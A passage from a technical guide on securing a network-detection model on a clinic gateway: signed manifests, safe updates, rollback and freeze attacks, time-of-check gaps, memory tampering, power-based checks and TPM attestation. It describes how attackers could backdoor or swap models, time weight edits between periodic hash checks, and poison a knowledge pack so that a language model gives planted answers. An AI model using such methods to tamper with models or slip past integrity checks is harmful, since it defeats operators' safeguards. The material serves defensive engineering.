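| Beside the model, unsigned | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
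| In `model.pin` | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds until someone approves the bad release |
| Compiled into the gate | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails if the publisher also supplies the gate |
| In a signed manifest | Holds, except against old releases | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| In protected hardware | Holds | Holds | The pin is safe, but the comparison fails | Holds until someone approves the bad release |

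### Signing models with Sigstore

A vendor that signs manifests in the traditional way has to guard a private key for years. With Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, the developer instead logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. The developer then signs the model, and a public log records the signature. Google recommends this as the default for models because developers have no long-lived key to protect and anyone can search the log for suspicious signatures. Someone who steals the developer's login can still sign a bad model, but the vendor may notice the entry in the log.

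The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing library in April 2025. The library supports ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It produces a separate signature file containing a manifest of the model's files. To verify a model, a program checks the signature, hashes the files again and requires every digest to match the manifest.

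The verifier also has to specify whose signature it expects. Anyone can obtain a Sigstore certificate in their own name, so attacker 2 could put a valid signature on a malicious model. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* therefore includes the IBM identity that should have signed the model and the service that authenticates that identity. On the clinic's gateway, these two settings would need the same protection as `vendor.pub`.

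Publishers have adopted signing unevenly. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Red Hat's *Model Transparency* describes the company's signing tool as a technology preview. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, a model library owned by Google, automatically signed uploads with the uploader's identity.

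There is less evidence that users check the signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models checks downloaded files against checksums automatically, but users have to verify signatures separately. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), AI assistants installing research software opened signatures or similar evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified none of it. That study did not cover machine-learning models, but it suggests that the gate should verify signatures automatically instead of leaving that to whoever installs the release.

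### From a matching digest to a trusted decision

A hash can establish only premise 1 below. Concluding from a matching digest that the model is the one that was tested also requires premises 2 and 3. Concluding from there that the clinic can trust the model's decisions requires premises 4 to 7.

1. **A file with the approved digest has the approved contents.** With SHA-256, this is practically certain.

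2. **The pin is the digest that someone approved.** This is true as long as no attacker can write to the place where the gate keeps it.

3. **The approved file is the one that the vendor tested.** This fails if the vendor tested the full-precision model and shipped a quantized one. A signature doesn't close the gap, since, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one can sign a good file. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose signed records of every step from the training data to the finished model, and regard model signing as only one building block of such a system.

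4. **The adapter is running this file.** The digest describes the bytes that the gate read. The adapter may be using a different model, or something may have changed the model in memory after loading.

5. **Everything around the model is the same as in the tests.** With a pin on `model.onnx` alone, a threshold of 1.0 breaks this premise and leaves the digest intact.

6. **The tests covered what the model meets in use.** A backdoor can pass any test that lacks its trigger, and attackers adapt their traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) counts 42 features of a connection that an attacker can influence, including packet sizes and timing. CoSAI suggests adding test results to the signed manifest, but the signature would show only that the vendor vouched for the results.

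7. **A model that did well in tests is right this time.** Suppose the tests show that the model wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ten-second periods. A day has 8,640 such periods, so the model would flag each device about nine times a day, including the patient monitor. The digest would match every time.

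## Replacing a pinned model safely

A permanent pin would block improved models as well as tampered ones. The clinic's vendor has to replace the model when attackers change their methods, when the model flags the patient monitor too often, or when someone finds a backdoor in it. The new file's digest doesn't show whether the change is an improvement or sabotage, so the gate has to rely on someone's approval. An attacker who can't defeat SHA-256 will try to steal or fake that approval.

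The administrator could enter each new digest by hand, but a vendor with hundreds of gateways will usually sign its manifests instead. The gate then changes its own pin whenever the signature is valid, so the vendor's signing key controls the pin on every gateway.

### Protecting the right to change the pin

*RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022), which covers firmware updates for small connected devices, points out that a firmware update is remote code execution by definition. If an attacker takes over the trusted signer, the device has few defences left. Keeping the signing key in special hardware helps less than it seems to if a server on the internet can request signatures from that hardware, because an intruder on the server can request them too.

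The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, limits what an attacker can do with one stolen key. The vendor keeps a root key offline and uses it to sign the list of keys for all other tasks. Another offline key signs the digests of the files. The key that regularly confirms which release is the latest can stay on a server, because it can't be used to approve a model. Each task can require several signatures, such as two from a set of three keys, so that stealing one key isn't enough. To replace a root key, the vendor signs the new list with both the old and the new root keys. A gateway that has been switched off for two years can then check each new list in turn.

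The clinic could also require approval from two parties. Moran and colleagues describe devices that accept firmware only if both its author and the operator who cleared it for use have signed it. Attacker 6 would then have to deceive the clinic's administrator as well. But a small clinic can do little to test a detector, so its administrator would probably approve whatever the vendor sent.

### A safe update, step by step

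Suppose the gateway runs release 41 and the vendor publishes release 42. Besides the digests, the signed manifest contains:

```
release:      42
expires:      2027-03-01
needs:        12 features, layout 3
signing_key:  vendor-2026
```

The clinic first changes the file permissions from the simple setup described earlier. `updater` can now write only to a folder called `incoming`, and the gate keeps installed releases in a folder of its own. The update then works like this:

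1. `updater` downloads release 42 into `incoming`. The gate copies it, up to a fixed maximum size, and checks only the copy, which `updater` can't change.
2. The gate looks up `vendor-2026` in its lists of trusted and revoked keys. If the key is trusted and not revoked, the gate verifies the signature with that key and no other.
3. It checks that 42 is higher than any release number it has accepted before.
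4. It checks that the manifest has not expired.
5. It checks that `flowstats` produces twelve features in layout 3.
6. It compares the size and digest of each file with the manifest.
7. A second copy of the adapter runs the new model beside the old one for a day. This copy has no `request.key`, so the gate will not act on its decisions.
8. The gate writes a new record with the release number, the manifest's digest and the folder's name, forces it to disk, and renames it over the old record. This switch is atomic, meaning that a power cut leaves either the old record or the new one and never a mixture.
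9. The gate keeps release 41 for a week and returns to it if release 42 fails.

The revocation list needs its own signature and version number. Otherwise, attacker 2 could replace it with an older list that doesn't include the stolen key.

The trial in step 7 is good at catching mistakes. If the old model flagged the patient monitor nine times in a day and the new one flagged it 400 times, the gate should keep the old model and alert the administrator. The trial is much weaker against sabotage, because the adapter that reports the results is untrusted and the trial may never trigger a backdoor. Attacker 1 could also make a good release fail by sending strange traffic during the trial, so a person should look at the results before permanently rejecting a release.

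### Returning to the last good release

Steps 3 and 9 seem to conflict. The gate rejects old releases because an attacker might reinstall a model with a known weakness, but recovering from a bad update requires an old release.

The gate can resolve this by storing both the highest release number it has accepted and the number of the release it is running. If release 42 fails, the running number goes back to 41 and the highest accepted number stays at 42. The gate can return only to the copy it has kept, and it still rejects release 41 if someone puts it in `incoming`. It deletes the old copy after a week without trouble, because otherwise an attacker who could crash the new model could force the gateway back to the old one at any time.

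If a fault appears after that week, the vendor can republish the old model as release 43. The model file is identical to the one in release 41, but this time someone with signing authority has decided to go back to it.

An attacker who controls the signing key for an hour could also sign release 4,294,967,295, the highest number that fits in 32 bits. The gateway would then refuse every genuine release because its number would be lower. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the framework's clients delete their stored version records when the vendor replaces the keys that sign them.

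### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested many of these checks on a Raspberry Pi 5 in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (October 2026). They used signed knowledge packs rather than detection models. A knowledge pack is a bundle of documents with a search index, which a language model on the device uses to answer questions. The update problem is much the same, since either way the device must decide whether to accept a set of data files with a signed manifest.

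Checking the signature and hashes took a median of 4.4 milliseconds over 20 runs, with the files already cached in memory. These checks rejected three attacks on integrity: a pack signed with an unknown key, a changed passage, and an index from a different build. They accepted six other attacks, which a second verifier stopped with additional checks:

| Accepted by signature and hash checks | What stops it | Equivalent at the clinic |
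| --- | --- | --- |
| An older pack (rollback) | A sequence number | Last year's model, whose weakness attackers know |
| The current version issued again (replay) | The same number, which must be higher and not just equal | Release 41 over and over, restarting the detector each time |
| An expired pack | An expiry time | A release that the vendor no longer wants anyone to install |
| A pack built for different search software | The name and dimension of the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching | A model trained on features in another order |
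| A pack signed with a revoked key | A key identifier, checked against the revoked keys | A release signed with a stolen key |
| The same, but naming the current key | Verifying the signature only with the named key | The same thief, lying about the key |

The second verifier rejected all nine attacks and accepted a valid new pack. It took 4.55 milliseconds, compared with 4.53 for the signature and hash checks alone, so leaving out the extra checks would save almost no time.

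The last attack in the table comes from a mistake in the researchers' first version, which accepted a signature from any key in its store but checked only the key named in the manifest for revocation. A thief could therefore sign with a revoked key and name the current one in the manifest. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw in review, fixed it and repeated the tests. An entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID (2026) describes a similar flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements The Update Framework. The program compared each new version number with zero instead of the last trusted number, so the rollback check always passed. Engineers who write such checks should test them with old releases and revoked keys as well as valid ones.

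The researchers left several assumptions untested:

- An attacker can't reset the stored sequence number.
- Changes to the lists of trusted and revoked keys are authentic.
- The device counts versions separately for each pack.
- It activates the same bytes that it verified.
- A crash in the middle of an update does no damage.

The first is the most doubtful at the clinic, because Attacker 4 can edit the stored number and an administrator who restores the gateway from an old backup may reset it by accident.

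Neither verifier could detect false content. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also made a pack with false passages and signed it with the current key, and both verifiers accepted it. The language model had previously answered 30 test questions correctly, but with the poisoned pack it answered none correctly and gave the planted answer in 14 cases.

### Updates that never arrive

If Attacker 2 only needs to block release 42, it doesn't have to change anything. The gateway then receives nothing, just as it would if the vendor hadn't published a release. The gateway can't distinguish the two cases by checking files, because there is no new file to check.

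The Update Framework's remedy is a signed statement that expires quickly. Every day, the vendor's server could sign a statement, valid for seven days, that release 41 is still the latest. If an attacker blocks all messages, the gateway's last statement expires within a week, and the gateway can raise an alarm even though it still can't get the update. It should keep running release 41 in the meantime, since switching the detector off would help the attacker more.

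Expiry only works if the gateway has the correct date. If an attacker can set its clock back every few days, the last statement never expires. Many cheap boards lose the time when the power fails, and the usual protocol for fetching it over the network doesn't authenticate the response by default. Moran and colleagues make the expiry time optional and recommend it for devices with a secure clock. This can be a local clock that never runs backwards, even through a power cut, or an authenticated remote source that is accurate within set limits.

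The sequence number doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the gateway has release 41 and has been offline for a year, the latest release is 50, and release 45 has a known weakness. If an attacker offers release 45, it passes the check because 45 is higher than 41.

A gateway with a connection but no reliable clock could request the latest release from the vendor's server and include a nonce, a value used only once, so that an attacker can't replay an old answer. A gateway with neither a trusted clock nor a connection can't determine whether a release is current. Moran and colleagues suggest showing the expiry date to the user, who normally knows the date, and asking for confirmation. That fails if the user is the attacker. Isolated sites also need longer expiry times. A ship that receives updates every 90 days needs statements that remain valid for at least 90 days, which lets an attacker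 withhold updates for that long before anyone on board notices.

### CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024

An update can be authentic, current and intended for the device, and still break it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of new behavioural detection rules, with no machine-learning model, to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor. About 8.5 million computers crashed, under 1% of Windows devices according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The file came from CrowdStrike through the normal channel, so a signature check would have accepted it.

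CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which listed 21 inputs for this type of rule, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. The mismatch had gone unnoticed since February because all earlier rules of this type, including those in the automated tests, had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the 21st input. One of the two new rules required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's validator, the program that checks rule files before release, expected 21 inputs and passed the file. The sensor then read past the end of its 20-entry list, got an invalid memory address and tried to read from it. Because this code ran in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer.

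CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024). By then, many machines were crashing at every restart. The number of connected Windows sensors did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until July 29.

The clinic could make the same mistake in step 5. If the manifest specifies twelve features but the model requires thirteen, the gate's check passes because it compares `flowstats` with the manifest, not the model. The trial in step 7 would reveal the error, since the second adapter would fail on its first real input. That adapter is an ordinary process, so the gateway and the old model would keep running.

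Within a week, CrowdStrike updated the sensor to check the length of the list. Soon afterwards, it added a check that the two counts match when it builds the sensor. It also began testing every new set of rules in the software that interprets them, and releasing rules in stages. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. However, customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks.

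Before the outage, customers could delay new versions of the sensor, but the rule files had no staged rollout. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can now set separate schedules for test systems and critical machines, or lock a group to a chosen version of the rules, which the company calls "content pinning". A customer who forgets to lift a pin ends up with an outdated detector, just as if an attacker had blocked the updates. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and put the computer into a safe mode.

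Microsoft (2024) announced that its security partners would have to release all product updates gradually and monitor the effects. It also built a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the whole computer. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) reports that Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, and that CrowdStrike is among the companies that have worked with it. Each vendor still has to move its own product out of the kernel, and in 2025 CrowdStrike maintained that kernel access remained critical.

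Cloudflare had a similar failure in November 2025, when a configuration file for its bot-detection system grew larger than expected and caused crashes across its network (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). Recording the file's size in a signed manifest would not have prevented this, because the manifest would have listed the larger size. The program that reads such a file needs to enforce its own size limit and safely continue using the previous file when a new one exceeds that limit.

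## Checking the model at load and while it runs

A hash check shows only whether a file matched its pin when the check ran. If the gate checks `model.onnx` at 02:00 and the adapter uses it to score the camera's traffic at 02:14, the model may have changed in between. An attacker who can change the model during that time doesn't need a replacement that matches the pinned hash. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap.

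Someone could swap the file after the gate has hashed it but before the adapter loads it. The file on disk could also change while the gateway is running, or the weights could change in memory after the adapter has loaded them.

### Swapping the file between hashing and loading

A program that hashes `model.onnx` and then passes the same path to the runtime for loading reads the file twice. Attacker 2 can leave the approved model in place for the first read and substitute another before the second. With a small model, the attacker has only milliseconds to make the swap but can try again at every restart.

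*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes checking models on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs them, partly to close the gap between checking a model and using it. But the paper's sample loader reads and hashes the file, then has the PyTorch library open the path again, so the file it loads may differ from the one it hashed. PyTorch also puts the model in ordinary memory, so the program still has to copy it to the GPU after the check.

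The clinic's gate avoids the problem by copying the model file into its own memory, then hashing that copy and handing it over. Keeping the file open isn't enough, because another process with write permission can still change it.

Memory mapping needs similar care. It lets a program start quickly with a large model because the operating system reads each part of the file from disk only when the program uses it. The system may also discard a part and read it again later, so if someone edits the file, the running model can pick up the edit without a restart.

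### Storage that checks what it reads

Linux can check data as it reads it from disk. dm-verity does this for a whole read-only partition, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page. fs-verity does it for individual files on a writable disk. The documentation's *fs-verity* page recommends it for files that are updated independently, so fs-verity suits a model better than dm-verity does.

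Both rely on a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the kernel check part of a file without reading the rest. A 10 MiB model has 2,560 blocks of 4,096 bytes. The kernel hashes each block to 32 bytes, and these hashes fill 20 more blocks. It then hashes those 20 blocks, and the results fit into a single block, whose hash is the root of the tree. To check one block of the model, the kernel hashes that block and the two hash blocks above it in the tree, which is 12 KiB instead of 10 MiB.

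When a program enables fs-verity on a file, the kernel builds the tree, stores it on disk and makes the file's contents read-only. Later reads fail if the data doesn't match the tree. If the adapter has mapped the file, a failed read triggers a signal that normally ends the process, so the detector stops instead of using a damaged weight.

An attacker who can write to the folder can still delete the file and replace it with another. The gate must therefore read the file's fs-verity digest from the kernel and compare it with an approved one, which is equally fast for a file of any size. But the fs-verity digest is computed from the tree's root and other details such as the file's size, so it differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest and the clinic would have to pin it separately.

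With fs-verity, the kernel checks data whenever it reads it from disk, but not while the data stays cached in memory. This adds little for the clinic's small model, because the gate reads the whole file once and the adapter never reads it from disk again. It is more useful for a model of several gigabytes that a program maps into memory.

### The models on Apple's devices

Apple protects the models that come with its operating systems in a similar way. According to Apple's *Signed system volume security*, a signed Merkle tree covers every byte on the system volume. On an iPhone, the bootloader checks the root hash, which Apple calls the seal, before it starts the kernel. The system also hashes data on every read from internal storage and doesn't pass on anything that doesn't match.

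In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues examined what happens without this protection. They jailbroke a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, removing some of Apple's restrictions, which let them make the system volume writable.

They then changed 16 bytes in the 208-byte weight file of a model that chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent one. On seven of eight test inputs, the model switched to the other answer with full confidence, and on the eighth it produced a tie. They also changed 64 bytes in a model that predicts whether someone will use a widget, which reversed its answer on every test input. In the code they inspected, they found no checksum, signature or other check of the weights at the time of use. A reboot sealed the volume again and restored the original predictions.

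The study describes the seal as a check at boot, while Apple says that the system also checks every read from storage. Making the volume writable probably turned off the read checks too, since the edited files loaded normally. The experiment therefore shows that nothing else caught the edits once the storage protection was off. According to the study, even an attacker with root access can't rewrite these models on an ordinary iPhone.

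The researchers used a virtual test device and called the models directly, so they didn't see any part of iOS act on a changed prediction. They may also have missed a check in code they didn't inspect. They didn't report the finding to Apple because exploiting it requires root access.

Agyemang and colleagues say that hashing each file at load would have caught all their edits and added little loading time. They are right about the time. At the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, hashing one of Apple's 1.42 MiB text-message filters would take about 5 milliseconds, while two of the three filters that the researchers timed took over 300 milliseconds to load for the first time. Hashing is less certain to catch deliberate edits, because an attacker who can unseal the system volume can probably also alter the program that does the hashing. It would help more against accidental damage and attackers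 who can only write to the model's file.

A fixed digest also doesn't suit every model. Apple marks three families of models as updatable, so a device can retrain them on its user's data. Retraining changes the weights, so the model would no longer match the digest of the shipped file. The device would need to approve each new version itself, and the program that retrains the model would become part of the trusted computing base.

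### Weights that change in memory

Once the adapter has loaded the model, checking the file cannot detect changes to the copy in memory. A bug in the adapter can overwrite a weight. Spoczynski and Melara also list malicious peripherals that write to memory without going through the processor.

Hardware faults can also flip bits. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *FATCAT* (2026) reports that a deliberately induced memory fault can make a robot behave dangerously until someone shuts it down. Error-correcting memory typically repairs one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but it can fail when more flip.

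Encrypting the memory doesn't by itself prevent tampering. *Tessera* (2026), a design for sending encrypted weights to the AI accelerators in edge devices, uses a form of encryption in which flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker who can write to the memory chips could therefore alter the model undetected. The paper calls this a critical gap and proposes a Merkle tree whose root hash stays inside secure hardware. A hash mismatch would stop the transfer before the altered weights reached the accelerator.

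Ordinary software can prevent some changes. On Linux, the gate can put the approved bytes in shared memory and seal it, so the adapter can read the bytes but not alter them. This protects against bugs in the adapter, but not against hardware faults or attacker 5. It also fails if the runtime copies the weights and rearranges them for speed, as many do, because the model then runs from the unsealed copy.

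The remaining option is to hash the weights in memory repeatedly. If the runtime has rearranged them, their hash won't match the file's digest, so the gate needs another reference digest, taken immediately after a verified load. The gate should also read the memory directly, since a hostile adapter could report the approved digest. Even then, the adapter could run a different model while keeping a clean copy for the gate to hash.

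*FATCAT* suggests saving time by hashing when the device is idle, or by hashing only the layers that matter most for safety. Hashing at idle is better for a small detector, because hashing only some layers would miss changes to the others.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes a small test vehicle whose control unit periodically computes a SHA-256 hash over the detection model's weights and settings. If the hash doesn't match, the vehicle switches to a verified backup. At the clinic, the gate could reload the approved model after a mismatch, which fixes the problem if a stray bit flip caused it. If the mismatch comes back, the gate should stop accepting the adapter's requests and raise an alarm.

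### How many decisions a change can affect

Suppose a larger site scores 500 devices every ten seconds, or 50 decisions a second, and the gate checks the weights every 60 seconds. If the weights change at a random time, the next check is 30 seconds away on average, so the change affects an average of 50 × 30 = 1,500 decisions. If the weights change just after a check, the change affects 50 × 60 = 3,000. With *r* decisions a second and a check every *T* seconds, the average is *rT*/2 and the maximum is *rT*.

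This assumes that hashing takes no time. If a pass takes 3.3 seconds, as it did for Dhekne's 1 GiB file, a change to the first weights just after the gate has read them goes undetected until the end of the next pass, 63.3 seconds later. The maximum then rises to about 3,170 decisions.

When a check fails, the gate can cancel any slowdowns it has approved since the last successful check and mark those decisions as doubtful in `decisions.log`. It can't recover the attacks that the altered model missed.

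Periodic checks miss any change that someone makes and undoes between two of them. With checks 60 seconds apart, a five-second change that starts at a random time has about an 8% chance of coinciding with one. An attacker who knows the schedule can alter the weights just after one check and restore them just before the next, affecting nearly 3,000 decisions without causing a check to fail.

Random timing makes it harder to hide a brief change between checks. Suppose that each second, the gate has a 1 in 60 chance of running a check. It still averages one check a minute, but now has a 60% chance of catching a change that lasts 55 seconds, even if the attacker knows the rule. However, a permanent change now goes unnoticed for 60 seconds on average instead of 30, with no fixed maximum. If the model is small, the gate can run a check every 60 seconds and extra ones at random times.

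### The cost for small and large models

How often the gate can check a model depends mostly on the model's size. The times below come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide. The last row is an estimate for a much larger model, based on Dhekne's speed.

| Model size | Time to hash on an ordinary processor | Share of one processor core, with one check a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
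| 10 MiB | 0.032 seconds (Dhekne) | 0.05% |
| 1 GiB | 3.334 seconds (Dhekne) | 5.6% |
| 8.6 GB | Up to 26 seconds (Gan and Ghodsi) | Up to 43% |
| 100 GB | About 5 minutes | One check takes longer than a minute |

The gate could check a 10 MiB model every second, which would use about 3% of a core and reduce the average exposure at the larger site from 1,500 decisions to 25.

For a language model with billions of weights, Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry system runs on the GPU and hashes the copy that the GPU will use, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the load. It doesn't cover later changes unless someone runs it again.

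In the paper's tests, the fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, which ordinary processors compute slowly. For SHA-256, which many processors have instructions to speed up, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast. The tests ran Sentry on a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory, and few gateways have such a card.

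Gan and Ghodsi also had to account for PyTorch scattering a model's layers across GPU memory. Copying the layers into one continuous block before hashing took an extra 8.6 GB for their largest model. Hashing them in place took only 54 MB extra.

Spoczynski and Melara say that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. These are general figures, not tied to a particular machine, but they are plausible. The connection they describe between processor and GPU carries 32 GB per second, so moving the model across it takes about three seconds.

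### Detecting changes from power use

A processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is handling. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses this variation to check a model without reading its weights, which helps when a vendor keeps them secret.

Before the device goes into service, one method runs the approved model 500 times on the same input and records the power use each time. It filters out most of the noise, chooses one recording as a template, and measures how closely the other 499 resemble it. Later, it runs the model on that input five more times and compares the new recordings with the template. If they resemble the template much less than the original 499 did, a statistical test reports a change.

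The Michscan experiments used four models on a microcontroller, a very small computer, with 100 unchanged and 300 altered copies of each model. The alterations were retraining the whole model to add a backdoor, retraining only the last layer on wrongly labelled data, and changing four weights in the last layer. With five recordings per check, Michscan classified all 1,600 cases correctly. It detected the backdoors from their altered weights. A known-answer test compares only outputs, so it can miss a backdoor if the test inputs don't contain the trigger. In a separate test on one model, Michscan detected all 300 changes to an early layer, including single-bit changes.

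With three recordings, Michscan caught only 9 to 27 of every 100 models with four changed weights, and wrongly flagged 26 to 77 of every 100 unchanged ones. Paul and Zuzak point out that the statistical test needs at least five recordings. This explains the missed changes better than the false alarms, because a threshold as strict as theirs should keep false alarms rare even with few recordings. The power use of unchanged models may have varied more than the test assumes, so the experiment that produced the perfect score needs repeating on other devices.

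A check that raises no false alarms on 400 unchanged copies is still statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75%. At one check a minute, that rate would produce about 11 false alarms a day.

Michscan also needs a new template for each device and after every model update, and each template must be made while the model is known to be clean. It can't distinguish tampering from a failing component. Paul and Zuzak assume that the device runs only the model, so the method suits a simple sensor better than the clinic's gateway, which runs many processes at once.

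On such a sensor, Michscan has an advantage over hashing because it measures the device from outside its software. An attacker who controls that software can make a hash check return any result, but can't directly change what a separate power meter records. They could still keep a copy of the approved model and run it whenever the test input arrives.

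## Attestation: proving to another machine which model is loaded

The gate's hash check of `model.onnx` is local, because software on the same gateway computes the hash and acts on the result. Suppose the vendor also wants to know which model each of its 500 gateways has loaded, so that its central server can ignore attack reports from those with a tampered model. A local check isn't enough, because an attacker may control the software that sends the result to the server. Attestation gives the server evidence that it can verify for itself.

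### Why a reported digest proves nothing

A digest that a gateway reports to the server doesn't prove which model is loaded. Attacker 4, who has root access, could install a model that scores every device at 0.05 and make the gateway send the approved 64-character digest from `manifest.json`.

If the server sends a fresh nonce and asks for the hash of the nonce followed by the model, an attacker can't reply with a stored answer, but can still keep a copy of the approved model and hash that. Signing the reply doesn't help if the key is in a file, because root can read it. Even a key locked inside a chip doesn't help if the chip signs whatever software sends it. The hardware must sign only a record that software can add to but can't rewrite.

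### Measured boot

A TPM, the security chip mentioned earlier as a place to keep the pin, holds such a record in its platform configuration registers. As the open-source project tpm2-software (2020) explains, software can change a register only by extending it. The chip joins the old value to a new measurement *m*, hashes the two together and stores the result:

*new = H(old ‖ m)*

Here ‖ means "followed by", and *m* is usually the digest of a program or file. According to Segall's *Authentication and Attestation*, the registers return to a known value at every boot, and nobody can freely overwrite them between boots.

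In a measured boot, each program measures the next one before starting it. If *r0* is 32 zero bytes, the clinic's gateway could build up one register like this:

```
firmware measures the bootloader:   r1 = H(r0 ‖ m1)
bootloader measures the kernel:     r2 = H(r1 ‖ m2)
kernel measures the gate:           r3 = H(r2 ‖ m3)
```

Written out in full, *r3 = H(H(H(r0 ‖ m1) ‖ m2) ‖ m3)*, so the final value depends on all three programs and their order. The model joins the chain easily, because the gate already computes its digest *d* before handing it to the adapter. The gate extends the register once more:

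*r4 = H(r3 ‖ d)*

The gate should add the adapter, the runtime, `features.json` and `threshold.txt` in the same way.

If the gateway loads a different model, with digest *d′*, the register holds *r4′ = H(r3 ‖ d′)*. To hide this, an attacker would need a value *x* for which *H(r4′ ‖ x) = r4*, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. As Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers*, this is why measurements can't be removed. Attacker 4 could replace the gate with a version that always extends the approved *d*, but at the next boot the kernel measures the altered gate before starting it, so *r3* changes.

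Attestation only works if the firmware code that starts the measurement chain can be trusted. Nothing measures that code, so an attacker who can rewrite it can send the TPM the approved values while starting different software. Manufacturers therefore usually put this code in memory that is read-only or hard to modify.

### A signed quote

A TPM quote is a signed report on the registers. The vendor's server obtains one like this:

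1. The server sends the gateway a random nonce.
2. The gateway passes the nonce to its TPM.
3. The TPM hashes the chosen registers and signs that hash together with the nonce, a clock reading and its own firmware version. The signing key never leaves the chip.
4. The gateway returns the quote, the register values and an event log, which lists every measurement in order.
5. The server checks the signature and the nonce. It then recomputes the chain from the log, checks that the result matches the quote, and looks up each measurement in its list of approved digests.

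The documentation page *TPM2 Quote* explains that the quote does not include the register values and that the log is unsigned. This is safe because editing either the values or the log produces a mismatch with the signed hash. The server needs the log to tell whether the kernel or the model has changed, which it can't determine from the final register value alone.

The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old quote, but it only shows that the signature is new. If the gateway has been running for 90 days, the new signature covers a 90-day-old measurement of the model. Later changes to the weights in memory don't change the register. If the gate also hashes the weights repeatedly, it can extend the register whenever a hash doesn't match, and the changed value remains until the next restart.

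A hijacked gateway could also forward the nonce to a clean gateway and return that gateway's quote. The server therefore needs a record of which signing key belongs to which gateway.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, set out common terms for this exchange in January 2023. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles:

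| Role | What it does | At the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The gateway, with its TPM |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against approved values and a policy | The vendor's attestation service |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The server that accepts or ignores attack reports |

One machine can have several roles, and the vendor might well run the verifier and relying party on the same server. The TPM manufacturer is also involved, because it vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

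The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the gateway gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns the result. Passports save work when several servers need the same result, but a passport valid for a day may still be in use after an attacker has taken over the gateway.

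Birkholz and colleagues assume that the environment that collects and signs the evidence is isolated from the code it describes. Otherwise, that code could forge evidence about itself. A TPM alone doesn't satisfy this requirement because it records only what other components send it. At the clinic, the gate has to measure the adapter, and the adapter must not have access to the signing key.

The vendor also has to update the list of approved values for every kernel patch, because each patch changes *m2*. If the update is late, a gateway that installs a security patch promptly will fail attestation while an unpatched one passes. The vendor has to add the new digest before the patch goes out, and remove the old one once most gateways have had time to install the patch.

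After the gateway fails attestation, the altered model keeps running, and the gate may keep acting on its requests. But the vendor can withhold something the gateway needs. In one example from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted model only after the device has passed attestation. In another, a protected timer restarts the device unless fresh attestation results keep arriving.

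### A standard format for the evidence

TPM quotes have their own format, and many small devices have no TPM. The IETF's more general format is the Entity Attestation Token, which Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define as a protected set of claims about a device or a piece of software. In July 2026, Frost, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component*, added a standard entry for a measured item, such as a file. They don't mention machine-learning models, but the entry suits one well. In simplified form, the clinic's token could contain:

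```
nonce:        the verifier's random value
device:       the gateway's permanent identifier
component:
    name:     model.onnx
    version:  42
    digest:   sha-256, followed by the model's digest
```

The nonce must contain at least 64 bits of randomness. An attacker who could predict nonces could collect signed tokens from a clean gateway, replace the model, and then replay the tokens.

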